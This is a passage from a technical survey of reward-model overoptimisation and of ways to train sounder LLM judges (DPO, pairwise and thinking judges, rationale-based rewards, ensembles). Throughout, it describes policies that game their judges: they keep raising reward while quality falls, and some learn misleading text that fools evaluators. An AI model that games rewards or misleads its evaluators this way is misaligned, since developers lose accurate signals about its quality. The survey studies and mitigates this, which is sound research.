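Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants, and this $\beta$ is unrelated to the weight of a KL penalty. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula from results for $n$ up to 1,000, then tested it successfully with $n$ up to 60,000.

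Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, while $\alpha$ stayed almost constant under reinforcement learning. Small changes in $\beta$ have large effects. If $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ falls from 0.5 to 0.4, the peak gold score rises from 1.36 to 1.79, and the policy reaches it at a KL divergence of 20 instead of 7. A larger reward model therefore delays the decline and lets the policy reach a higher gold score first, but the formula still predicts a decline.

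The fall says something about the kind of mistake the reward models made. Suppose a learned reward equals the gold reward plus independent noise, and both follow a normal distribution with variances $\sigma_r^2$ and $\sigma^2$. Choosing responses with a high learned reward then gives a gold reward that is, on average, a fixed share of it:

$$\frac{\sigma_r^2}{\sigma_r^2 + \sigma^2}.$$

Under that assumption, more optimisation wastes effort on noise but never makes the policy worse. Since the gold score fell, simple noise cannot be the whole explanation. Gao and colleagues mainly blame distribution shift. For example, a reward model may learn that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

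Gao and colleagues also found that a policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Adding a KL penalty had an effect like stopping early. It kept the policy closer to its starting point but did not improve the gold score at any given divergence. They warn that the result for the penalty may depend on their settings.

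They found no clean rule for the effect of the amount of training data. Aouad and colleagues have since proposed one. They treat the rewards of possible responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. With $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, they prove that no policy can gain more than

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}},$$

where $p$ is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the original policy cannot raise this ceiling. More data helps, but slowly. If $pM$ rises from 10,000 to 100,000, the ceiling rises by only 11 per cent.

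Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, scalar reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and up to 300,000 comparisons. The predicted form explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in gold reward. Developers can use it as a rough guide to how much optimisation their data can support, but it only gives an upper bound on the gain and does not predict how far gold reward will fall in a careless run. They also optimised by selecting or reweighting sampled responses, which is gentler than hundreds of rounds of gradient updates.

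### Decline without a separate reward model

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that ordinary DPO has the same problem, even though it trains the policy directly on a fixed set of labelled pairs. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. For each method, they tried seven strengths of the restraint towards the reference model. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset, and they used the models' win rate in place of a gold score.

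Win rates rose and then fell as the policies moved further from the reference model. When this movement was only weakly constrained, the 6.9-billion-parameter models often had their highest win rates after a quarter of one pass through the data. Smaller models declined sooner, and IPO, with its fixed margin, declined least. The formula that Gao and colleagues had fitted to reinforcement learning also fitted these win rates well. Correcting for length changed the shape of the curves but did not remove the decline, so verbosity was not the only cause.

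DPO has no separate reward model that could misjudge new responses, so the decline must have a different explanation. Rafailov and colleagues point to responses that are absent from the data. Suppose a dataset has two responses to a prompt, and annotators preferred each of them once. The DPO loss is lowest when training changes both probabilities by the same factor. If the reference model gave the two responses equal probability, the loss is just as low for a policy that gives each of them 50 per cent as for one that gives each of them 1 per cent and the other 98 per cent to a third response that nobody has rated.

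Online DPO offers some protection here, because a policy that favoured the third response would soon produce it, and the judge would then compare it with others. How much this helps depends on how accurately the judge assesses unfamiliar responses.

### Pairwise judges in training

The fullest evidence on pairwise judges comes from the story-writing experiments of Raychev and colleagues. Their gold evaluator is Qwen3-32B, which they trained as an answer-only judge on the Reddit votes in LitBench. It agrees with 79 per cent of the vote-derived labels on 1,000 held-out pairs. The team used it to relabel about 21,800 other pairs of human-written stories, then trained judges with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters on those pairs. They trained the answer-only judges on the correct answer letters and the thinking judges with GRPO.

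The team used the judges to train policies of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters with online DPO, mostly for about 460 steps. They saved a set of stories every ten steps and calculated Elo ratings from the gold evaluator's comparisons between snapshots. These ratings are Bradley–Terry scores on the chess scale, where a 100-point lead means winning about 64 per cent of comparisons and a 300-point lead about 85 per cent.

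Thinking judges agreed with the gold evaluator more often at every size. Yet the answer-only judge produced the policy with the higher peak in seven of the eight settings where the team tried both:

| Policy size | Judge size | Answer-only lead in peak Elo | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7B | 4B | 113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4B | 0.6B | 41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4B | 1.7B | 145 | 104 to 239 |
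| 4B | 4B | 135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4B | 8B | 41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4B | 14B | 269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8B | 4B | 302 | 158 to 573 |

The average lead is 126 points, and five of the eight intervals exclude zero. Averaging each run's five best snapshots gives the same seven settings and a lead of 107 points. Each setting had only one run per type of judge, and the intervals come from resampling the stored comparisons, so they do not include variation between training runs.

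Policies trained by thinking judges also lost more after their peak, falling by an average of 130 points by the final snapshot, compared with 60 for policies trained by answer-only judges. In one run with a 4-billion-parameter policy and a thinking judge of the same size, the rating based on the judge's own verdicts rose from 1,808 to 1,972 between steps 320 and 460, while the gold rating fell from 803 to 501. The two ratings use separate scales, so their values cannot be compared, but a rise in one alongside a fall in the other is the pattern expected from overoptimisation.

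Measuring from the peak overstates the decline, because the highest of 47 noisy ratings is probably high partly by chance. In the same set of runs, the rating of a policy trained by an off-the-shelf thinking judge jumped from 414 to 542 between steps 450 and 460. An average fall of 60 points could therefore be mostly noise. Noise is a less convincing explanation for the larger fall under thinking judges, unless their runs were also noisier.

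A further experiment compared two versions of a 4-billion-parameter thinking judge, one saved after 250 training steps and the other after 300. The earlier version agreed with 79.2 per cent of the gold labels and the later one with 82.3 per cent, but the policy trained with the earlier version was better. This is a single comparison with a smaller set of training prompts. However, both versions had the same format and training method, which avoids the biggest difficulty in comparing thinking and answer-only judges.

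### Larger judges, larger policies and weaker restraint

Using a judge larger than the policy still helped. For a policy with 4 billion parameters, the average of the five best ratings was 1,467 with an answer-only judge of the same size, 1,513 with an 8-billion-parameter judge and 1,630 with a 14-billion-parameter one. The improvement was less regular with thinking judges, where the 8-billion-parameter judge gave a slightly better result (1,488) than the 14-billion-parameter one (1,437).

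The type of judge also affected whether extra parameters were more useful in the policy or the judge. With 12 billion parameters split between the two, answer-only judging gave better results with the 8-billion-parameter model as the policy (1,645 to 1,513), while thinking judges gave better results with it as the judge (1,488 to 1,402). One possible reason is that larger policies find a thinking judge's weaknesses sooner. With a 4-billion-parameter thinking judge, the largest policy peaked around step 130 and the next largest around step 320, while the two smaller ones were still near their best at the end. Gao and colleagues had found that policy size hardly affected when the peak came, but they measured timing by KL divergence and tried only two sizes.

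Raychev and colleagues also varied $\beta$, the strength of the restraint in online DPO, from 0.1 down to 0.002. The weakest restraint gave the highest peak gold rating, 1,122, compared with about 378 for the strongest. Ratings generally rose as the restraint weakened, although 0.02 did slightly better than 0.01.

This appears to contradict the summarisation experiments, where weak restraint brought an early decline. The $\beta$ runs used an answer-only judge and lasted only 260 steps, so they may have ended before any decline began. In a short run, strong restraint can prevent more improvement than damage. The $\beta$ runs may also have benefited from fresh pairs, whereas the summarisation runs kept training on the same fixed dataset. The result supports weak restraint for short runs that stop before the decline begins, but it does not identify a $\beta$ that would be safe for a long run.

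### How far to trust the gold ratings

The main weakness of the story-writing experiments is that the gold evaluator is an answer-only Qwen3 model, as are the judges that did best. If training on verdicts alone gives models the same preferences about unfamiliar stories, policies trained with the answer-only judges would learn those preferences, and the gold evaluator would reward them for it. Raychev and colleagues suggest a version of this, in which judges fall back on the preferences of their original models when stories no longer resemble the training data, but they have not tested it.

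A second judge, Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507, compared stories from the best snapshots in two settings with a 4-billion-parameter policy, using 40 pairs from each setting. Stories from the answer-only side won 17 comparisons in the setting with 4-billion-parameter judges and 25 in the setting with 14-billion-parameter judges. Together, that is 42 out of 80, or 52.5 per cent (95 per cent interval, 41.7 to 63.1).

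Raychev and colleagues call this result inconclusive, and it does leave open which stories are better, but it is more informative about the size of the advantage. The gold ratings in these two settings differ by 135 and 269 points, which correspond to win rates of about 68 and 82 per cent, or 60 wins out of 80 overall. The second judge's result is well below that. That judge was given each pair in only one order and followed different instructions, and position bias would have pulled its result towards an even split. Even so, the large leads in the table seem to be partly due to the gold evaluator's own preferences.

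The stories also became less varied while still receiving high ratings. In the setting where the policy and judge both had 4 billion parameters, 94 per cent of the stories from the best answer-only snapshot began with the same line. A reader might like any one of these stories, and a judge that compares two at a time cannot detect that thousands of others start the same way. A simple count of repeated lines measured this repetition, which neither the gold rating nor the second judge did.

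The two kinds of judge differed in training method as well as format, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of reasoning. A thinking judge trained with a different method might do better. All the models also belong to one family and wrote only fiction.

### What static accuracy predicts

If a judge's mistakes were pure noise, its static accuracy would be enough to predict the result of training. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, work out the relation for independent, normally distributed errors. Their integral simplifies to a short formula. If the reward model's accuracy is $a$, the share of the learned reward that reflects real quality is

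$$\frac{\sigma_r^2}{\sigma_r^2 + \sigma^2} = \sin^2\!\left(\pi\left(a - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\right).$$

An accuracy of 75 per cent gives a share of one half, 79.2 per cent gives 0.63, and 82.3 per cent gives 0.72. The later of the two thinking judges should therefore have trained the better policy. It did not, which suggests that its mistakes were systematic or became more frequent on the policy's own stories.

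The mathematics of DPO shows why the location of a mistake matters. Let $\Delta$ be the policy's log-probability margin for the better story over the worse one, relative to the reference model. A correct label gives the loss $\ell_+ = -\log\sigma(\beta\Delta)$ and a wrong one gives $\ell_- = -\log\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$. The gradients differ by

$$\nabla\ell_- - \nabla\ell_+ = \beta\,\nabla\Delta.$$

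The error in the update therefore depends on $\nabla\Delta$, which varies from pair to pair. Two judges can make the same number of mistakes but push the policy in quite different directions. Scattered errors may largely cancel out, whereas repeated errors in favour of the same stock ending add up.

Wen and colleagues used ten scalar reward models to test how accuracy relates to training results. They varied the models by reversing different shares of the labels in their training data, then used each model in turn as the gold standard for the other nine. They measured how much of the gain available from training on the gold model a policy achieved when it trained on another model instead. The rank correlation between accuracy and this measure was 0.75 for best-of-$n$ and 0.61 for PPO. Reward models with similar accuracy still produced policies of quite different quality. The correlations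 may overstate how well accuracy predicts training results for real judges, because randomly reversed labels produce errors that are less systematic than a shared bias towards length or clever endings.

The choice of test pairs made some difference. Testing on five responses per prompt instead of two raised the correlation for PPO slightly, from 0.64 to 0.67, but this advantage largely disappeared when the cost of labelling was held constant. For PPO, testing whether a reward model could recognise the best responses among good ones was also more informative, probably because the policy soon stops producing poor ones during training. Sampling the test responses from the policy's own starting model brought no consistent improvement.

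Frick and colleagues had nine scalar reward models label responses from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, then used DPO to train a policy on each set of labels. Visitors to the comparison site Chatbot Arena voted on the results. The best policy scored 1,216, against 1,178 for the original model. Four of the nine policies scored slightly below the original model, although the differences were within the margin of error. The policy trained with the largest reward model, which had 340 billion parameters, scored lowest.

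Accuracy on a large set of human votes was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.77. Scores on the older benchmark RewardBench correlated negatively with the human ratings. Both figures are uncertain because there were only nine models, which gives the correlation of 0.77 a 95 per cent interval from about 0.2 to 0.95. The team had also chosen models that already did well on RewardBench, and a narrow range of scores makes any correlation less reliable. A reward model's score in its weakest category predicted the results somewhat better than its average did, which would make sense if training exploits whatever the reward model judges worst.

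The experiment provides little evidence about decline, however, because all the training responses came from the original model, so the reward models never judged responses from a changed policy. It tested whether static accuracy predicts success on familiar responses, which is the easier part of the problem. Raychev and colleagues cite these two studies and a 2025 study by Kim and colleagues as earlier evidence that static accuracy can predict training results poorly.

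The results justify using static accuracy to reject weak judges. In the story experiments, for example, trained judges produced policies with much higher peaks than off-the-shelf judges did. But the results do not justify choosing one good judge over another because it is three points more accurate.

### The dispute about thinking judges

Researchers broadly agree that a policy can keep gaining reward while the quality of its outputs falls, and that a larger judge usually delays this but doesn't prevent it. They disagree about whether a judge should reason before giving its verdict. Liu and colleagues, who reached the opposite conclusion from Raychev and colleagues, found that policies trained by judges that reasoned first earned high ratings from the gold evaluator, while those trained by judges that gave only a verdict declined badly.

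The gold evaluator was gpt-oss-120b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. It labelled data for Qwen3 judges of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, most of which scored one response at a time. With answer-only judges, every policy eventually received almost the maximum reward while its gold score collapsed. With larger judges, the gold score peaked higher and collapsed later. A KL penalty did not prevent the collapse. A smaller experiment with pairwise judges, which used win rates over every pair as the reward, had the same outcome. In that experiment, the thinking judge agreed with 94.8 per cent of the gold labels and the answer-only judge with 90.0 per cent.

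Static agreement again predicted policy performance poorly. An answer-only judge with 14 billion parameters and a list of criteria for each prompt scored 89.7 for agreement, where 100 is perfect, but the policies trained with it still declined. A thinking judge with 4 billion parameters scored only 85.9, yet the gold evaluator rated its policies far higher.

Those ratings are inconclusive because the policies got them by producing misleading text like that in the Arena-Hard outputs. The gold score rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly, which suggests that the policies had learned a trick. The story-writing runs stopped at about 460 steps, too soon to show whether the same would happen there.

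The two studies conflict less than their main findings suggest. Liu and colleagues' successful thinking judges were first trained to imitate the gold evaluator's written reasoning. When they trained thinking judges through GRPO alone, as Raychev and colleagues did, the policies optimised against those judges declined much like the policies optimised against answer-only judges. Both studies are therefore evidence against thinking judges whose training rewards only the verdict.

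Answer-only judges did best in the study with an answer-only gold evaluator, while judges that had copied the gold evaluator's reasoning did best in the study with a reasoning one. Each experiment may therefore have measured how closely a judge resembled its gold evaluator on unfamiliar responses, rather than how well it recognised quality.

Raychev and colleagues propose testing this by comparing the gold evaluator with the original model it came from, on the same human-written stories and the same early and late stories from the policy. If the two agree more and more on later stories, the gold evaluator is probably reverting to the original model's preferences. This test would not show which stories people prefer. To find that out, readers would have to compare stories from both kinds of policy without knowing their origin, and an 80% chance of detecting a preference as slight as 55 to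 45 would require about 780 independent comparisons.

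## Making the judge sounder before training starts

Two judges can match the labels equally often and still train very different policies, so developers need another way to compare them before training begins. One way is to check the reasons that thinking judges write down. Several groups have used those reasons both to test judges and to train them. Other groups have tried to make reward models harder to exploit, mostly working with scalar models.

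### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini as judges of advertising copy. The user wanted short advertisements, with a 100-character limit, for a product called Tips. The message was to be that playing in advance relieves stress. Response A never named the product and exceeded the limit. Response B named the product and stayed within the limit, but left out the idea of playing in advance. Human experts and both models preferred B.

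The models gave different reasons. o3 checked the lengths and identified the missing name. o3-mini praised B for its emoji, clear labels and a heading that read "Under 100 Characters", but never checked whether the advertisements kept to the limit. A policy trained against such a judge could learn to claim that it had followed an instruction when it hadn't.

Researchers, most of them in Alibaba's Qwen team, use "deceptive alignment" as the name for this fault, in which the judge gives the right verdict for a bad reason. Elsewhere in AI safety, the term describes a model that behaves well during training to hide goals of its own, which is not what happens here.

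A correct verdict is weak evidence that the judge reasoned well, because there are only two possible answers. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with mathematics, where a faulty argument seldom produces the correct number. Suppose a judge knows the better response in 60 pairs out of 100 and guesses in the other 40. It will guess about 20 of those correctly, so its accuracy will be about 80 per cent, and about a quarter of its correct verdicts will be lucky guesses.

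On HelpSteer3, the critique was flawed in 26 per cent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts, 34 per cent of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and 44 per cent of those from a specialised 7-billion-parameter judge. Some of these critiques may have been sound, since the test compared them with what human annotators wrote, and annotators can overlook a good reason.

### Counting the reasons that match

The Qwen team's measure, rationale consistency, is the share of human annotators' reasons that a judge also finds. The team took 250 pairs from each of HelpSteer3's domains and had GPT-5 split the annotators' comments into separate reasons, dropping vague remarks and repetitions. They kept pairs with three to seven reasons. The judge then lists its own reasons in order of importance, and a second language model scores how well they match each human reason, from 0 to 1. The team calls this procedure MetaJudge.

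Each of the judge's reasons can count towards only one human point. Without that rule, a broad remark such as "B follows the instructions better" could earn credit for several specific observations. If $H_k$ is the set of human points for pair $k$, and $S_k$ is the highest total score that any one-to-one matching gives, then

$$\text{rationale consistency} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{S_k}{|H_k|}.$$

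In the advertising example, o3 found three of the four human points and scored 0.75, while o3-mini found none and scored 0. Across the whole test, the two models had similar accuracy, but o3-mini's consistency was almost 50 per cent lower.

The best of 19 models scored only about 0.4. Each model could list only five reasons, so the highest possible score on a pair with seven human points was 5/7, and a valid reason that no annotator mentioned received no credit. A score of 0.4 therefore does not mean that 60 per cent of a model's reasons were bad. The measure is more useful for comparing judges. Replacing the matching model with a stronger one hardly changed the scores, and the ranking of judges was similar on a separate set of creative-writing pairs, with a rank correlation of 0.85. The team had dropped the pairs on which its three annotators disagreed, leaving 207 of 350, so the results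 on this set provide little evidence about stories that divide readers.

### Rewarding the reasons as well as the verdict

Training a judge only on its verdicts made its reasons worse. The Qwen team measured consistency before and after training, and had DeepSeek-R1 label flaws in the individual reasons. One common flaw was one-sided praise, which commends one response without comparing it with the other:

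| Judge | Consistency, HelpSteer3 | Consistency, creative writing | Reasons with one-sided praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.25 | 0.24 | 18% |
| Trained on verdicts only | 0.21 | 0.17 | 62% |
| Trained on verdicts and reasons | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.05% |

The team suggests that the verdict-trained judge often picks a winner first and then praises it. Checking evidence takes effort and seldom changes the reward, so training gradually removes it. The team's findings are direct evidence for the possibility, raised earlier, that a judge's reasoning can become perfunctory while its accuracy holds up. This might also help explain why thinking judges trained only on verdicts produced weaker policies in the story-writing experiments, although nobody has assessed those judges' reasoning.

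The remedy multiplies two rewards:

$$R = R_{\text{verdict}} \times R_{\text{reasons}}.$$

The first factor is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. The second is average precision, a measure from information retrieval that also rewards putting the important reasons first. For each reason that matches a human point, it takes the share of reasons listed so far that match, then adds these shares and divides by the number of human points. If the verdict is correct, there are four human points, and the judge's first, third and fourth reasons match, the reward is $(1 + 2/3 + 3/4)/4$, or about 0.60. If the third, fourth and fifth matched instead, it would be $(1/3 + 2/4 + 3/5)/4$, or about 0.36.

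Unlike the consistency bonus that Raychev and colleagues tried, this factor has an effect under GRPO, because it differs between judgements in the same group. So the judge can learn to prefer better reasons even from a group in which every verdict is correct.

The team also tried rewarding only the reasons, and the judge began to give verdicts that contradicted them. That reward didn't depend on the verdict, so the judge could get the full reward for a good list of reasons and then pick either response. Multiplying the two rewards makes good reasons and correct verdicts appear together, but it cannot show that the reasons led to the verdicts. A judge can list the reasons a person would give and still reach its verdict in some other way.

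Judges trained on both did better on benchmarks than judges trained on verdicts alone. With the larger of two starting models, accuracy rose from 84.9 to 87.1 per cent on RM-Bench and from 75.7 to 82.0 per cent on JudgeBench. The team then used the two versions of this judge to train policies from the same starting point. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, the policy scored 41.1 before training, 62.0 after training with the verdict-only judge and 69.1 after training with the judge trained on both. On the benchmark's hard prompts, the two trained policies scored 19.1 and 21.2 respectively, with overlapping confidence intervals.

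The creative-writing gain is large, but Liu and colleagues' policy misled the judge used in that same benchmark, so a higher score there does not settle whether readers would like the stories more. Consistency also improved much less on creative writing than on HelpSteer3, the source of the training data. For fiction, the main effect was to prevent the loss that verdict-only training caused.

### StepFun's judge and its verifier

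According to *Step 3.5 Flash*, StepFun builds its judge in two stages. It first fine-tunes its own instruction-following model on judging prompts, then trains it by reinforcement learning on selected preference pairs. The loss is similar to the one for a scalar reward model, but the judge's confidence apparently replaces the difference between two scores. A correct verdict would therefore incur a higher loss when the judge is less confident.

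A verifier called MetaRM checks the judge's reasoning and lowers the judge's training reward for correct verdicts based on flawed logic. (A different method from 2024, which updates a reward model during policy training, has the same name.) In StepFun's comparison over 200 steps of policy training on an internal model, the judge trained with MetaRM gave results 0.5 to 3 per cent better on every benchmark than the judge trained without it. StepFun doesn't name the benchmarks, so the result may be weak evidence about open-ended tasks.

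Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe a verifier of this kind in more detail in *R-Align*. Most of them work at StepFun, but the verifier in *Step 3.5 Flash* may differ from theirs. Their verifier, MetaRM, receives a reference explanation of why one response is better and extracts the decisive factors. It then checks whether the judge's explanation names them, and returns a pass or a fail. The judge earns a reward of 1 only if its verdict is correct and its explanation passes.

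Two existing judges, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, had almost the same accuracy on three benchmarks. On HelpSteer3 they scored 74.7 and 74.1 per cent. But 59 per cent of RRM-32B's correct verdicts had unsound explanations, against 40 per cent for Qwen3-14B. Training the same 8-billion-parameter policy against each judge produced a steady rise in reward in both runs, but the policy's average benchmark score kept improving with Qwen3-14B and collapsed with RRM-32B.

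The team then trained new judges and used them to train policies, comparing each response with a fixed reference. The starting policy averaged 53.9 on eight benchmarks of mathematics, science, code, instruction following and conversation:

| Judge size | Policy score, untrained judge | Policy score, judge trained on verdicts | Policy score, judge trained on verdicts and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
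| 8B | 58.1 | 57.6 | 59.7 |
| 14B | 59.1 | 59.4 | 61.7 |

Training the judge on verdicts alone therefore barely improved the policy. Adding the verifier raised scores by about two points. The largest gains were on WildBench and Arena-Hard, two tests of general requests, but scores on some other benchmarks fell.

Lai and colleagues also propose a stricter score that counts a verdict only if its explanation passes. On HelpSteer3, this score had a correlation of 0.95 with the policies' results, compared with 0.37 for ordinary accuracy. But the comparison covers only about seven judges, and the 95 per cent intervals overlap, running from roughly 0.68 to 0.99 for the stricter score and from −0.53 to 0.88 for accuracy.

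Gemini 3 Pro largely set the standard for a sound explanation. It wrote the reference explanations and, in the benchmark tests, also decided which judges' explanations matched them. For HelpSteer3 it summarised human comments, but for the other datasets it was given only the label and worked out a justification itself. Gemini 3 Pro also had the lowest rate of unsound explanations of any judge, 5.6 per cent on HelpSteer3 against 11.7 per cent for GPT-5 with reasoning. The score may therefore partly measure resemblance to Gemini. The team checked 53 of Gemini's decisions against human annotators and found close agreement, with an F1 score of 0.90, but the annotators worked from the same reference explanations.

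### Making a few human critiques go further

Few preference datasets include people's written reasons for their preferences. A strong model cannot simply replace these reasons without a human critique for reference. In a small test on 49 critiques, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly judged whether they were sound 73 per cent of the time on its own and 92 per cent when it compared their main arguments with a human critique.

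RM-NLHF, a method from the team that ran that test, therefore trains a scoring model to predict how well a judge's critique would match a human one, then uses its predictions on pairs without human critiques. A correct verdict always earns 1, and a good critique adds a bonus. This is gentler than the Qwen team's method of multiplying the scores for verdict and reasons, under which a correct verdict with no matching reasons earns as little as a wrong one. After 100 steps of policy training, four outside models preferred the policy trained with this judge in 52 per cent of comparisons and the one trained with a verdict-only judge in 39 per cent. The preferred policy's responses were also shorter, so length does not explain the preference.

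Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, argue that a single number wastes most of what a human critique contains. They train two helpers on 12,000 pairs with human critiques. One reads a new pair and lists the key points that a good critique should cover. The other marks each point as matched, missing or incorrect in the judge's critique. With $m$ matched, $u$ missing and $e$ incorrect points, the quality of the critique is

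$$q = \frac{2m}{2m + u + 2e},$$

so a misstatement costs twice as much as an omission in the denominator. A critique with three points matched, one missing and one incorrect scores 6/9, or 0.67. A correct verdict earns 1 plus a multiple of $q$, and a wrong verdict earns 0.

Li and colleagues also use the marked list of missing and incorrect points when every judgement in a group is wrong, because all the rewards are then 0 and GRPO has nothing to learn from. They show the judge one of its failed critiques with the list, but not the right answer, and ask it to try again. If the new verdict is correct, it replaces the old one, so the group's rewards differ and GRPO can learn from them. They also subtract the group's mean reward without dividing by the standard deviation, which avoids magnifying small differences in $q$.

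The team added 48,000 pairs with labels but no critiques and tested the judges on seven benchmarks. The Qwen3-4B judge averaged 62.9 per cent before training, 65.9 after training on verdicts alone, 66.3 with RM-NLHF and 69.2 with EnGRICH. The Gemma3-12B judge averaged 70.3 per cent with EnGRICH and 67.4 with verdict-only training. EnGRICH's advantage was smaller on LitBench, the set of Reddit stories, where the larger EnGRICH judge scored 69.6 per cent and a judge trained by ordinary DPO scored 69.3.

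A baseline that rewarded consistency with human reasons, apparently the Qwen team's method, averaged 65.9 per cent with Qwen3-4B, no better than verdict-only training. But it could use only the 12,000 pairs with human critiques, while the verdict-only judge was trained on five times as many. That it still matched that judge suggests the reasons carried a good deal of information.

In a 100-step policy-training test, the policy's score on Arena-Hard's creative-writing prompts rose from 15.2 to 19.2 with the verdict-trained judge and to 21.4 with the EnGRICH judge. On IFEval, which uses a program to check whether responses follow precise instructions, the score fell from 84.8 to 83.7 with the verdict-trained judge and rose to 87.1 with the EnGRICH judge. The IFEval result matters more than its size suggests because no language model scored the responses.

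### Learning from its own agreement

Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ConsistRM*, do without human reasons and try to do without human labels as well. The judge produces eight judgements of each pair, and its own past and present verdicts supply the label. If a verdict for the first response counts as −1 and one for the second as +1, the label in round $n$ is

$$\hat y_n = \text{sgn}(s_{\text{now}} + s_{\text{past}}),$$

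where $s_{\text{now}}$ is the average of the eight current verdicts and $s_{\text{past}}$ is the average of the labels from earlier rounds. Suppose five of the eight verdicts favour the first response, giving −0.25, but three of four earlier labels favoured the second, giving 0.5. The sum is positive, so the label favours the second response. The three judgements that agree with it earn 1 and the five others earn −1. If the sum is zero, the pair earns no reward. Judgements that agree with the label can also earn an extra 0.1 if their critiques are among the closest in meaning to the rest of the group.

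ConsistRM raised an 8-billion-parameter judge's average on five benchmarks from 70.9 to 73.5 per cent, compared with 72.5 after training on human labels. Across four starting models, it beat training on human labels by 1.0 to 1.6 points. The memory of earlier labels matters most. Without it, the 8-billion-parameter judge averaged 70.4 per cent, slightly worse than before training. ConsistRM also reduced position bias. On two benchmarks that counted a verdict only if the judge gave it with the responses in both orders, a 4-billion-parameter judge trained with ConsistRM averaged 65.2 per cent, compared with 61.3 for one trained on human labels.

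The method still depends partly on human labels. Liang and colleagues first used them to remove the pairs on which all eight of the model's verdicts matched the human label, which left the harder pairs.

Labelling pairs by the majority of a judge's own verdicts can remove random errors, but it strengthens systematic ones. If a judge gets a certain pair wrong 70 per cent of the time, a majority of eight verdicts gives the wrong label 81 per cent of the time, a tie 14 per cent and the right label only 6 per cent. A judge that reliably overrates stories with a trite moral would learn to overrate them more consistently. Liang and colleagues report benchmark accuracy but not the results of policy training, where this kind of error would do the most harm.

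### Hardening reward models against exploits

An answer-only judge or a scalar reward model gives no reasons to check. Most work on making reward models robust has used scalar models and has tried to find or prevent exploitable errors directly.

One approach is to train several reward models and distrust responses on which they disagree. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) repeated the gold-model experiment of Gao and colleagues with ensembles of scalar models that differed only in their random starting points. It compared the average score with two cautious alternatives: the lowest score in the ensemble, and the average minus a multiple of the variance. If five models all give one story a 3 and give another 6, 5, 5, 4 and 0, the second story wins on the average, 4 to 3. The first wins on the lowest score, 3 to 0, and on the average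 minus half the variance, 3 to 1.8.

The cautious scores almost eliminated overoptimisation in best-of-$n$ sampling. They reduced it in reinforcement learning, and adding a small KL penalty prevented it in those experiments. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) also used scalar models, but found that ensembles only reduced reward hacking, because all the members sometimes made the same mistake. For example, policies trained to be helpful drifted towards writing lists, which every member scored highly. Ensembles worked better when their members were pretrained separately than when they differed only in fine-tuning, presumably because the members shared fewer errors.

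Disagreement among the models in an ensemble can reveal an error only if some of them avoid it. If a preference for lists comes from the labels, every model trained on those labels will tend to learn it. The same limit would apply to an ensemble of pairwise judges, which would also take a lot of compute to run.

Adversarial training looks for exploits before the policy can find them. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train an attacking model to write poor responses that the target reward model scores highly and that are unlike the target's training data. They used a low score from a second reward model as a sign of poor quality. Adding these responses to the training pairs as the rejected side made the reward model more robust and policy training against it more stable. The reward models were scalar. Because the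 search relies on the two models disagreeing, it can miss an exploit that both models score highly, as an ensemble can.

Unlike the other studies here, *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) tests pairwise models as well as scalar ones. A language model lists the qualities that should make a response better, such as accuracy or relevance, then rewrites responses to improve or damage one quality at a time. This gives pairs with a known winner and a known reason. Other pairs differ mainly in incidental features such as style and are labelled as ties. Training on both kinds of pair raised average accuracy on RewardBench by up to 5.4 per cent and helped the models choose the best of many sampled responses.

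The approach depends on the language model correctly identifying which qualities make a response good. That may be straightforward for a factual answer, but for a story the model has to classify a surprising ending as either a cause of quality or incidental, and a mistake would affect thousands of training pairs.

### What a fix before training can guarantee

Some properties of a judge hold for every response because they follow from the way the judge operates. For example, averaging the probabilities from both orders of presentation removes any dependence on order, and a win rate cannot exceed 1. Learned properties, such as attention to evidence or indifference to length, come from training examples and may not hold for responses unlike them.

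The RM-NLHF experiments show that a learned check can quickly go out of date. A frozen model that scored the judge's critiques was accurate at first, but became less accurate as training changed those critiques. A version that kept learning from new critiques stayed accurate. This happened while training the judge, before any policy was involved, but a frozen judge faces the same difficulty when the policy's responses change.

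More thorough testing gives only limited protection, because an exploit too rare for the test to find can still spread during training, as the trite moral did. If developers test a judge on 3,000 responses from the starting policy and find none that it overrates by a full unit, they can be 95 per cent confident that such responses make up less than 0.1 per cent of that policy's output. But if their share were 0.1 per cent, it would rise to 96 per cent under the optimal policy at a β of 0.1.

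Several of the policy-training tests also ran for only 100 or 200 steps, whereas Liu and colleagues' policies apparently needed at least 700 to learn to produce misleading text.

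## Updating the judge while the policy trains

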